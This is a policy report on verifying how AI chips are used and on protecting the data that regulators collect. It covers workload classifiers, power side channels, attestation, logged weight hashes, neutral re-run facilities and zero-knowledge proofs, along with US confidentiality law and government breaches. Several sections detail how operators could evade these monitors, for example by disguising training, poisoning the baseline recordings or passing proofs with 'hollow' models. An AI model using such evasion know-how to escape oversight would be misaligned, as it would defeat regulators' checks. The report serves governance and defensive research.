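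The workload classifiers with the least overhead use readings that chips already produce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Over about 1,400 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Reading the counters did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed profiling tool adds 12 to 53 times the original running time. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who had studied how the classifier worked, and it caught 43–87% of these before it was trained on them. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, which matters more because leading models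 are not trained on a single chip.

The regulator sees no code, data or weights, but the results are reliable only if the counter readings are genuine. A company that controls its own machines could replay last week's readings. A customer renting chips normally can't do that, so this method suits a cloud company checking its customers better than a government checking Google.

A government could use its own sensor to check what a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of the classifier's training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%.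 The most effective updated only a small set of extra weights and mixed those updates into ordinary inference. The classifier detected it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when weights change. However, someone has to fit the probe inside the data centre and probably guard it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. A firm hiding training would therefore have to make it resemble the firm's own inference, not just look unlike training. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000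 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would need to combine readings before sending anyone to investigate.

The monitor's weak point is the recording of honest work it learns from. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. It still caught nearly all undisguised training, so a test using only that would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recording.

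A power meter for the whole building is much easier to install than thousands of probes. In each step of a large training run, which takes about a second, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. This hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

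Those detection rates come from simulated power readings, not a real data centre. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might have an innocent reason to install one, because the rhythm can cause problems for power grids. Some ordinary inference is also regular enough to set off the detector.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the format of the numbers and even on their values, so a firm can run its declared work with less energy and use the savings for undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a verifier with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because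 hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work hid at least 41%. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% when the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and several other restrictions applied.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation produces evidence about the software itself. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how it works on processors with a protected area:

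1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software and does not reveal the software itself.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
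4. The machine returns a signed report containing the hashes and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, uses the random number to confirm that the report is fresh, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

The verifier learns from the report that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. If both sides have examined that program and know it cannot change a model's weights, the report is good evidence that the machine was only doing inference. It reveals nothing about the users' questions or the model's answers.

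The same hardware lets two parties run a test using private data that neither will show the other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, each side encrypts its data so that only an agreed program can decrypt it, and the hardware signs the program's result. A regulator could test a model this way without obtaining its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation.

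An attestation report covers only the machine that produced it and the software it was running at the time. A firm could attest its inference servers and leave out the rest, or restart a machine with different software between reports. To catch both, the regulator would need a complete list of the firm's chips and some way to establish what each one was doing at all times.

The hardware is also poorly suited to guarding against the firm that holds it. Cloud companies buy it to reassure customers, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack to keep overhead very low. A firm under inspection may have sole physical access to its chips for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and the hardware it relies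 on. Fixing a flaw in the silicon itself usually requires replacing the chip.

Attestation is also uncommon in commercial AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers Nvidia's confidential computing through the interface customers use to access its models.

### Shavit's logged snapshots

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training after it has happened. According to Samar Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the verifier trusts. The weights would stay with the developer. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random, read their logs, and ask the developer to explain the hashes.

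To show where a hash came from, the developer produces a record of the training run that includes the data, settings and saved weights. The verifier repeats a few short stretches of the training to check that each set of saved weights leads to the next. The developer has to store the hashes before it knows which chips the inspectors will choose, so it can't alter only the hashes that will be checked.

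Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 20,000 chips for training, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as for missing servers. If it did, the developer would have to admit to the run, leave the hash unexplained, or forge a training record.

The scheme is even simpler for a cluster that only serves users. A finished model's weights don't change, so the chips should log the same few hashes until the firm installs a new version. The developer might still keep a small set of trainable weights somewhere the logging software doesn't cover.

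The main worry with the training records is that a developer may be able to forge a plausible record of training that never took place. Researchers are still designing tests to catch this. The logging software would also have to resist tampering by the chips' owner, and no such system is in use. Someone also has to open the training record to check it, which again raises the problem of keeping its contents secret.

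### Re-running samples where both sides can watch

One option is to open the records in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a centre, which repeats a sample of the declared work and reports only whether the declaration is correct. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

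*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains how the verifier and the developer can divide responsibility for security. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The developer controls the outer room, where it blocks unapproved cables and radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The developer also limits how much data the facility may send out. If the facility can send only "pass" or "fail", a dishonest inspector can steal very little. At one bit per answer, copying the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would take eight trillion tests. A regulator that could choose its own tests might still learn a valuable fact from a single answer, so both sides would have to agree in advance on which tests it may run.

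Checking inference by re-running it is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on how they group the calculations. *DiFR* (2025) therefore checks the firm's recorded answers instead of requiring identical new ones. The verifier runs the declared model over each question and answer, using the same settings and random seed, and checks whether the discrepancies are larger than rounding would explain. Larger discrepancies suggest a different model, lower precision or altered settings.

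The firm must not be able to choose which records are checked or rewrite them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world to hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The firm would keep the original data and produce whichever records the verifier later selected. If a firm misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there were.

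The firm could also watch the device, because an optical splitter would give it a copy of everything going to the verifier. The design has no processor that both sides must trust. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. It is meant to make it infeasible to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, at least by cable, but it would not detect the hidden training directly.

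Choosing chips for the facility is also difficult. If it uses the same chip model as the developer, a hidden flaw in that model could mislead both, but if it uses a different one, someone has to convert the developer's code. Simulating the developer's chip in software avoids both problems, but an expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that this costs around 10,000 times as much as running the actual chip.

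### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared building. The firm first publishes a hash or similar commitment to its weights. When it runs the model, it produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the firm's chips.

Producing the proof takes far more work than producing the answer. In 2024 one leading system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That may be fast enough for an occasional test, but not for serving millions of users. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and preferred the shared facility.

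Even if proofs took less computation, firms could still cheat in some ways. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's paper on covert compute cites 2026 research in which an operator could use a "hollow" model to pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation. Proofs also cover only the work the firm chooses to prove, so valid proofs for every answer a chatbot gave would not show what the firm's other chips were doing.

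### A month of inference

Suppose a firm states that 20,000 H100s ran only inference for 30 days. At a third of their peak speed, they could have performed 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold. The regulator would want these records:

- a register of the chips and a log of their hours;
- attestation reports and hashes of the weights, from every machine;
- readings from a power meter that the regulator owns;
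- hashes of all traffic into and out of the cluster;
- the questions, answers and weights themselves, which stay with the firm.

After the month ends, the check would run as follows:

1. The regulator confirms that every chip in the register has attestation reports covering all 720 hours, and that the weight hashes changed only when the firm declared a new version.
2. Its software searches the power readings for the rhythm of training.
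3. It picks 3,200 traffic hashes at random, and the firm brings the matching records and the model into the shared facility.
4. The facility confirms that the records match their hashes and that the declared model could have produced the answers.
5. It estimates how many chip-hours and how much energy the month's traffic should have needed, and compares them with the log and the meter.

If everything agrees within the permitted margin, the regulator receives the word "pass".

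No one has assembled this whole system. Some parts exist only as proposals, and others have worked on a single chip or in a simulation.

At full speed, the cluster could perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the month. If the A100 results held for H100s, a firm checked only by a power meter could hide 41% of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about twice the EU's threshold. Re-running the work would reduce the hidden amount to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in the best case. That is below the threshold, but a firm that hid this much every month would reach the threshold in a little over three months, so the regulator would have to add up the margins across months.

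The firm could also try to cheat by running some training while inspectors record what honest inference looks like, attacking the chips so that they sign false reports, or carrying a trained model out of the building on a drive. Each of these is difficult, and hiding a large run would probably require several at once.

Some information would leak even if everyone followed the rules. The power readings and traffic volumes would reveal how busy the firm's service is. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of some models. The regulator should therefore keep only the alarms and leave the raw readings in the sealed device or the shared facility. The check would also create a new privacy risk, because the firm would have to store a month of users' conversations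 in case the regulator selected them.

A true declaration might also mislead. Developers use inference to write synthetic training data and to generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. They could run this inference on one cluster and update the weights on another. The first cluster would pass the check with a true declaration, although the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute. The regulator would have to find out what the outputs were used for, which none of these methods is designed to show.

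### What works now, and what needs new chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's feasibility study of April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. The ones that matter most for checking workloads are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works now | Billing records, workload classification with a cooperative operator, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Classification that resists evasion, location checks by software, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
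| Needs research and often new chips | Tamper-resistant counters for operations, attestation that withstands a hostile government, proofs of training, a separate guard processor beside each AI chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed a cryptographic approval |

Regulators can already use methods that rely on a firm's cooperation, but a treaty between rivals would depend mostly on methods that still need research. The study cites an estimate that developing the new hardware would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years. A new requirement would also not affect chips already in use.

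Research since April has made parts of the study out of date. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari did so in June. He also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power readings, but October's building-meter simulations produced some. The study's claim that confidential computing cannot span several GPUs is based on an older source, and Nvidia has since advertised encrypted links between its Blackwell chips. Making a chip secure against its owner is a harder problem and remains unsolved.

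Experts' estimates for developing hardware checks that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief. The board suggests starting with audit trails and self-reporting. It also thinks operators could add tamper-detecting power meters to existing machines, although these could not show what a computation contained.

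Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible. He distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid reporting will mostly try to exploit software weaknesses, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group could attack some chips with commercially available laboratory equipment. A government could open a chip and rewire its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors who later cut open a random sample could find the damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses seals that are easy enough to break but hard to break unnoticed.

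This is a sensible standard for checking large clusters, where a cheat must alter thousands of chips and inspectors need to find only one. It has two weaknesses. A government could hide a flaw in the original design, which would affect every chip the factory made without leaving signs of tampering on any of them. Evidence of tampering also arrives late. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a uranium store may have weeks before anyone can build a bomb, but a developer can copy and use a model as soon as training ends.

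### Would a one-word answer satisfy a court?

A legal duty to allow checks should be easier to defend if the checks reveal less. US courts consider how intrusive an inspection is when they decide whether it is reasonable, and the EU's AI Act limits officials to data that are "strictly necessary". A company would also have a weaker claim for lost trade secrets if the regulator never received any.

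The government might argue that a test that yields only a yes or no is not a search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), federal agents tested a white powder that a delivery company had found in a damaged parcel. The Supreme Court held that the test was not a search, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. The Court used similar reasoning for a drug-sniffing dog in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005).

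The comparison fails as long as training a large model is legal. In *Caballes* the Court distinguished the thermal imager in *Kyllo*, which could detect lawful activity inside a home. A device that reports "training" discloses a lawful business activity that the firm may have good reason to keep secret. If Congress made it a crime to exceed a compute limit, and the device reported only violations, the government's argument would be much stronger. Collecting only a small amount of data may also be a weak defense, because in *Chatrie* the Court refused to excuse a search on the ground that it covered only two hours.

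Bolting a regulator's power meter to a company's supply cable may also be a taking of property, which would require compensation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a New York law that made landlords accept a cable company's wires and boxes on their buildings. It held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small the space. The Court added that the state could still require landlords to install their own smoke detectors, so a law that made the company buy and own the meter would be legally safer. But a regulator has more reason to trust a meter that it owns. Compensation for a few inches of cable would be cheap, and the government could also require the meter as a condition of a licence.

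Both sides also need a reason to believe that the device, whoever builds it, does only what its designers promise. Governments have been deceived about this before. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world, and read those governments' messages.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends one simple, published design that both sides have examined. The firm would scan the finished devices, take some apart at random, and limit what they can transmit. The regulator would inspect the seals on the devices in use. This could work for a power meter but would be far harder for an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and a design its maker closely guards. A judge deciding whether to let the government impose such a device would need evidence about everything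 it can record, as well as the one word it is supposed to report.

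## Keeping the collected data secret: confidentiality laws and government breaches

Even a regulator that wants only a yes-or-no answer will probably have to collect some records, and most checks now in use collect far more. Suppose a company applies to BIS for a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia. Its application lists 20,000 chips, the building's address and security measures, a dozen customers and their owners, and the engineers who run the site. American law protects that file fairly well from a reporter, but it lets a senator or an FBI agent see it and does little to stop a foreign spy from stealing it.

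### Keeping the file from the public

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. According to the U.S. Code, it covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", its confidential statistics, and its income and spending, so chip counts and customer lists would qualify. A convicted official loses their job and faces a fine and up to a year in prison.

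The Trade Secrets Act (*§ 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) applies to federal officers and employees and a few others, such as private-sector staff on loan to an agency. It does not mention ordinary contractors, so it might not cover the outside body that CSET wants to run the servers for location checks. The Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property* explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant disclosed confidential information and knew it was confidential. An official who carelessly leaves a server open to hackers does not commit this crime. Cases are also rare. TRAC, a research service that tracks federal prosecutions, lists two in the 2026 fiscal year on its page *Sec. 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally*.

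The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act. The general law on agency decisions normally lets them ask a court to stop a planned disclosure, but it does not cover BIS's export decisions, so the company in the example might not have this remedy.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, and its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold "confidential" commercial information. For decades, most courts required the agency to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. That test changed after a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. A trial judge found that any harm to the shops would not be substantial and ordered the release. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association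 took up the case, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts.

In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the grocers by six votes to three. The Court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some genuine harm to the business. A 2016 amendment to FOIA may restore part of the harm requirement, because it lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm from releasing it. Lower courts disagree about what the amendment adds to Exemption 4.

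A developer that keeps its training compute secret should easily meet the *Argus Leader* test, but it can't claim the exemption for the size of a new cluster it has announced to investors. The exemption matters most when companies volunteer information, as the Trump administration prefers, because there may be no special confidentiality law that applies. An agency that wants candid answers should promise secrecy in writing, though under *Monsanto* it might have to pay compensation if it breaks the promise.

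Licence files have stronger protection. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act, requires BIS to withhold information obtained through licence applications, required reports and investigations. The Commerce Secretary can release it if they find this is in the national interest, without having to warn the company first. The U.S. Code's *§ 6744. Confidentiality of information*, which covers chemical inspections, does require a warning before a similar disclosure, unless the warning would harm national security or law enforcement. Congress could add the same requirement to the export law with almost no burden on BIS.

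The Commerce Department has interpreted this kind of secrecy broadly. In a case that Justia reproduces, it refused to name the holders of export licences because a rival could combine the names with other information and learn something valuable. The same facts may still become public through other records, such as ocean shipping manifests, although CustomsMobile notes that a shipper can ask customs officials to keep its name and address confidential.

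The Defense Production Act protects survey answers if the president deems them confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows disclosure only if the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule, including a contractor, faces a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Because it covers contractors, the clause is better than the Trade Secrets Act for a privately run database.

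The Defense Production Act's frequent lapses create another risk, because a reporter could argue that its confidentiality clause lapses too. An arms-control group made a similar argument after the previous export law expired. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003) and let the Commerce Department withhold the licence data. The court relied partly on signs that Congress wanted the protection to continue, and a developer might not find such signs for the Defense Production Act. Congress could settle the question by making the clause permanent.

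### Who can see it anyway

A senator is much more likely than a reporter to obtain the data. BIS must give export information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction over the subject if the committee's chair or ranking minority member asks for it. The committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee votes that withholding it is against the national interest. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, so compliance depends largely on their restraint. The Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, can also see the information.

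The FBI can probably get data that BIS collects under export-control law. Agencies that enforce export controls must share information with one another when they need it for enforcement, and BIS may share it with other agencies case by case. The Justice Department opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the previous export law's ban on "public disclosure" did not stop Commerce from giving files to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Defense Production Act bars officials from "disclosing" information and doesn't include the word "public", so a developer would have a somewhat better argument against officials sharing its survey answers with other agencies.

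The collected data can also become public through court cases. If prosecutors charge one of the data centre's customers with smuggling, the file may become evidence. A judge can allow only the lawyers to see the most sensitive pages, but defendants have a right to evidence that helps them, and trials are normally public.

### The chemical-plant database

These laws do not prevent hacking. The closest precedent for the theft of a register of AI data centres is a January 2024 intrusion at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on computer security. CISA ran a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists, and companies filed reports in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

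The system held information that companies had submitted since 2007. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, this included the plants' addresses, the amounts of dangerous chemicals and their containers, and the types of fences, locks and alarms. It also included the companies' analyses of their own weaknesses. Separate files held personal details of people who wanted access to sensitive areas, so that officials could check them against a terrorist watch list.

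The hackers got in through a flaw in a product that staff used for remote access. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with the product's flaws. The earliest date it gives for the intrusion is four days later. The hackers installed a program that let them run commands on the device, and used it several times over two days. A supplier and an outside researcher alerted CISA, which took the system offline on 26 January.

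It is unclear whether the hackers took anything. In June, CISA (2024) told the companies that it had found no evidence of theft, that it had encrypted all the data, and that the keys were hidden from the hackers. But an April notice to Congress, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later attached to a letter, disclosed that copies of the keys were in the same system, although CISA believed the hackers could not have seen them. Because the "antiquated" system recorded so little, CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence".

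CISA sent its letters to companies 146 days after it found the intrusion. Press reports revealed the intrusion in March, but plant managers were not formally notified until June that an intruder might have the plans for their alarms. CISA offered 18 months of identity protection to some of the people whose information was in the files. In March 2025, Grassley was still asking whether the agency had finished its investigation.

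The hackers might have found much less if CISA had deleted old files. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* notes that the programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, about six months before the intrusion. CISA had a reason to keep the files, since it hoped Congress would revive the programme, but it could have taken the database off the network in the meantime.

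### The Commerce Department's email

In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital passes that give users access to their mailboxes. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work on government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major hacks, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

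One of the mailboxes belonged to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Anchorage Daily News' *Chinese hackers breach email of Commerce Secretary and State Department officials* (2023) noted that her department had imposed the export controls that Beijing was denouncing. The hackers first reached Commerce data on 6 June. Microsoft told the department on 23 June and cancelled the key the next day, so the hackers had access for up to 18 days.

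The State Department counted about 60,000 emails stolen from its accounts. Commerce never published a figure and probably could not have calculated one. State had paid for a premium licence that logged every time someone opened a message, and an alert built on those logs exposed the whole operation. Commerce had no such licence, so Microsoft had not kept those logs for it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the missing logs prevented Commerce from making a complete assessment. In August the House Oversight Committee (2023) asked Commerce for a briefing on the impact.

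There is no public evidence that the hackers took licence files. But officials discuss applications by email and attach documents, so a copy of the Malaysian company's file could be exposed through email even if the database is well protected. The main change after the breach was to logging. The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge, and Microsoft made many of its premium logs free.

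Breaches of this kind have continued. In November 2026 the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports about their customers took systems offline after a hack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, reported that the bureau had not disclosed what the attackers might have seen. A few days later Washenko (2026), in *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*, reported a breach of the system that Canada uses for permits covering military goods and technology. Those permit records are very close to what BIS would hold on chips. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*, reported that hackers also entered a Homeland Security network that companies use to share sensitive information with officials.

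### Ten safeguards

Lawmakers could attach any of ten safeguards to a law on compute data. Some would have reduced what hackers could find in 2023 and 2024, while others deal with careless or dishonest officials:

| Safeguard | Effect on the two breaches | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Fewer plant details and names to steal | Fewer facts to cross-check |
| Leaving records with the firm | No central store of security plans | Travel, and a risk that the firm alters the records |
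| Independent auditors | A break-in exposes one auditor's clients, not a whole industry | Fees, conflicts of interest, less direct evidence |
| Coarse or aggregated figures | Stolen plant data is less use to a saboteur | Small discrepancies disappear |
| Limits on reuse | None | Agencies may miss links between cases |
| Access logs | Both agencies can work out what the hackers took | Storage, and staff to read the logs |
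| Deletion dates | Old plant files are gone before the hackers arrive | No long history to compare |
| Breach notices | Plants can change their security months sooner | A notice may alert the hackers |
| Penalties for officials | None, since no official leaked anything | Staff may become too cautious to share |
| Compensation | No prevention, but victims recover some losses | Public money, and disputes over proof |

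Leaving records with the firm would have protected the chemical plants best, because CISA's inspectors visited them anyway and could have read the security plans there. The Defense Production Act similarly lets a company keep its original records on site if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with the government on a written statement of what the records contain. A certified copy would still be exposed to a breach of government systems, but a statement might contain only one figure, such as the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors could then check that figure against the company's logs under managed access, as at a chemical plant.

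A firm could rewrite its logs before the inspectors come. To avoid suspicion, it could send BIS a hash of each month's logs, which would expose any later change. A hash does not prove that the logs were accurate when the firm made them, so BIS would still need something to compare them with, such as the chip maker's sales records.

The same method makes it easier for BIS to delete data. The agency needs old records because smuggling cases can take years, but it could delete its copy after a year, keep the hash, and require the firm to store the original for five years. A fixed deletion date would be much easier to enforce than the open-ended duty in the EU's AI Act. American agencies also need an approved schedule before they destroy federal records, so Congress or BIS would have to plan for deletion from the start.

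Coarse figures suit some questions better than others. If BIS only wants to know whether a training run passed 10²⁶ operations, a yes or no is enough. But a yearly total rounded to the nearest 20 million chip-hours could be off by 10 million, which on H100s is enough for a training run above the EU's threshold.

Aggregated figures can also reveal an individual company's data. Suppose BIS reports that a state has 300,000 advanced chips and only two companies own them. The company with 120,000 can subtract its own and learn that its rival has 180,000. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies passed its reporting thresholds, so regional breakdowns would often have this problem. The U.S. Code's provisions on American investment abroad allow officials to release anonymised data if this serves national security, but removing names does little to protect companies' confidentiality in an industry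 this small.

Outside auditors are a weaker protection than they appear. A private company already held the Commerce emails, and its mistakes let the hackers in. A chip auditor would need to follow the same security rules as an agency and face criminal penalties for leaks, which the Trade Secrets Act may not provide. BIS might also end up storing one company's chip records on a competitor's machines, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell cloud services to government.

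Of the safeguards listed, logs offer the most benefit for their cost. They would not have kept anyone out, but they could have helped both agencies tell victims what had happened, which neither could do for months. Someone also has to read the logs. Intruders had access to Pentagon personnel records for about nine months before anyone noticed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny*).

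The government should notify companies of a breach within days. Investigators sometimes need to watch an intruder quietly, so the law could allow a short delay if a senior official approves it in writing. CISA's delay of 146 days was far too long for data about alarms and locks. A delay that long would be equally dangerous for a data centre, whose owner would want to move guards and change access codes.

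Limits on reuse restrict what officials can do with the data, but they don't stop spies from stealing it. A company may accept that BIS will use its customer list to catch smugglers but object if the FTC uses the list in a consumer case. A complete ban on sharing data between agencies would be unwise, because BIS should be able to tell the FBI about a serious crime. Congress could instead require BIS to record a written reason for each transfer in the access log.

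Compensation would help honest companies accept the other risks, but current law offers little after a hack. A claim under *Monsanto* covers property taken by the government, not by a foreign spy. Congress could copy the right to sue from the chemical weapons law and extend it to thefts that basic security would have prevented. The company would still have to prove that the leak caused its loss.

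### The people in the file

The Malaysian application also names engineers and the owners of customer companies. A company's lawyers can negotiate over its trade secrets, but these people may not know that BIS has their names. Stolen personal data can also be misused for longer than compute figures, which lose value in a few years, because details such as a date of birth stay useful to a thief for life.

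Personal information has its own legal protections. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has separate exemptions for personal privacy, and in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) the Supreme Court held that a corporation has no "personal privacy" under one of them. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies disclose records they look up by a person's name. People can sue over intentional or wilful violations, but generally only for financial losses. In 2022 the government agreed to pay $63 million to settle claims over the theft of background-check files on some 22 million people. The Privacy Act covers only American citizens and permanent residents, so most engineers in Malaysia would have no claim under it.

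The chemical database held details of 506,191 people. Every record had a name and date of birth, but fewer than 1% had a passport number or similar identifier, so at most about 5,000 people faced the worst risk. Collecting less data limited the risk, but CISA had no home addresses either, so it could not write to the people affected. It asked their employers to notify them, voluntarily and without payment. A better arrangement would give each person a code, leave the contact details with the employer, and require the employer to forward any breach notice.

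Spies may want names more than chip counts. Sherman (2026), in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, compared hackers' theft of data on thousands of FBI employees to handing a foreign adversary a gold mine. A list of the engineers who can log in to a leading developer's cluster would show a spy whom to bribe, threaten or trick. BIS rarely needs that list to check a chip's location or count its hours, and inspectors who do need it could read it at the data centre. The names of customer companies' owners are harder to leave out, because the November rule depends on knowing who they are. BIS could check these names against its records and, for customers that raise no concern, keep only the result.
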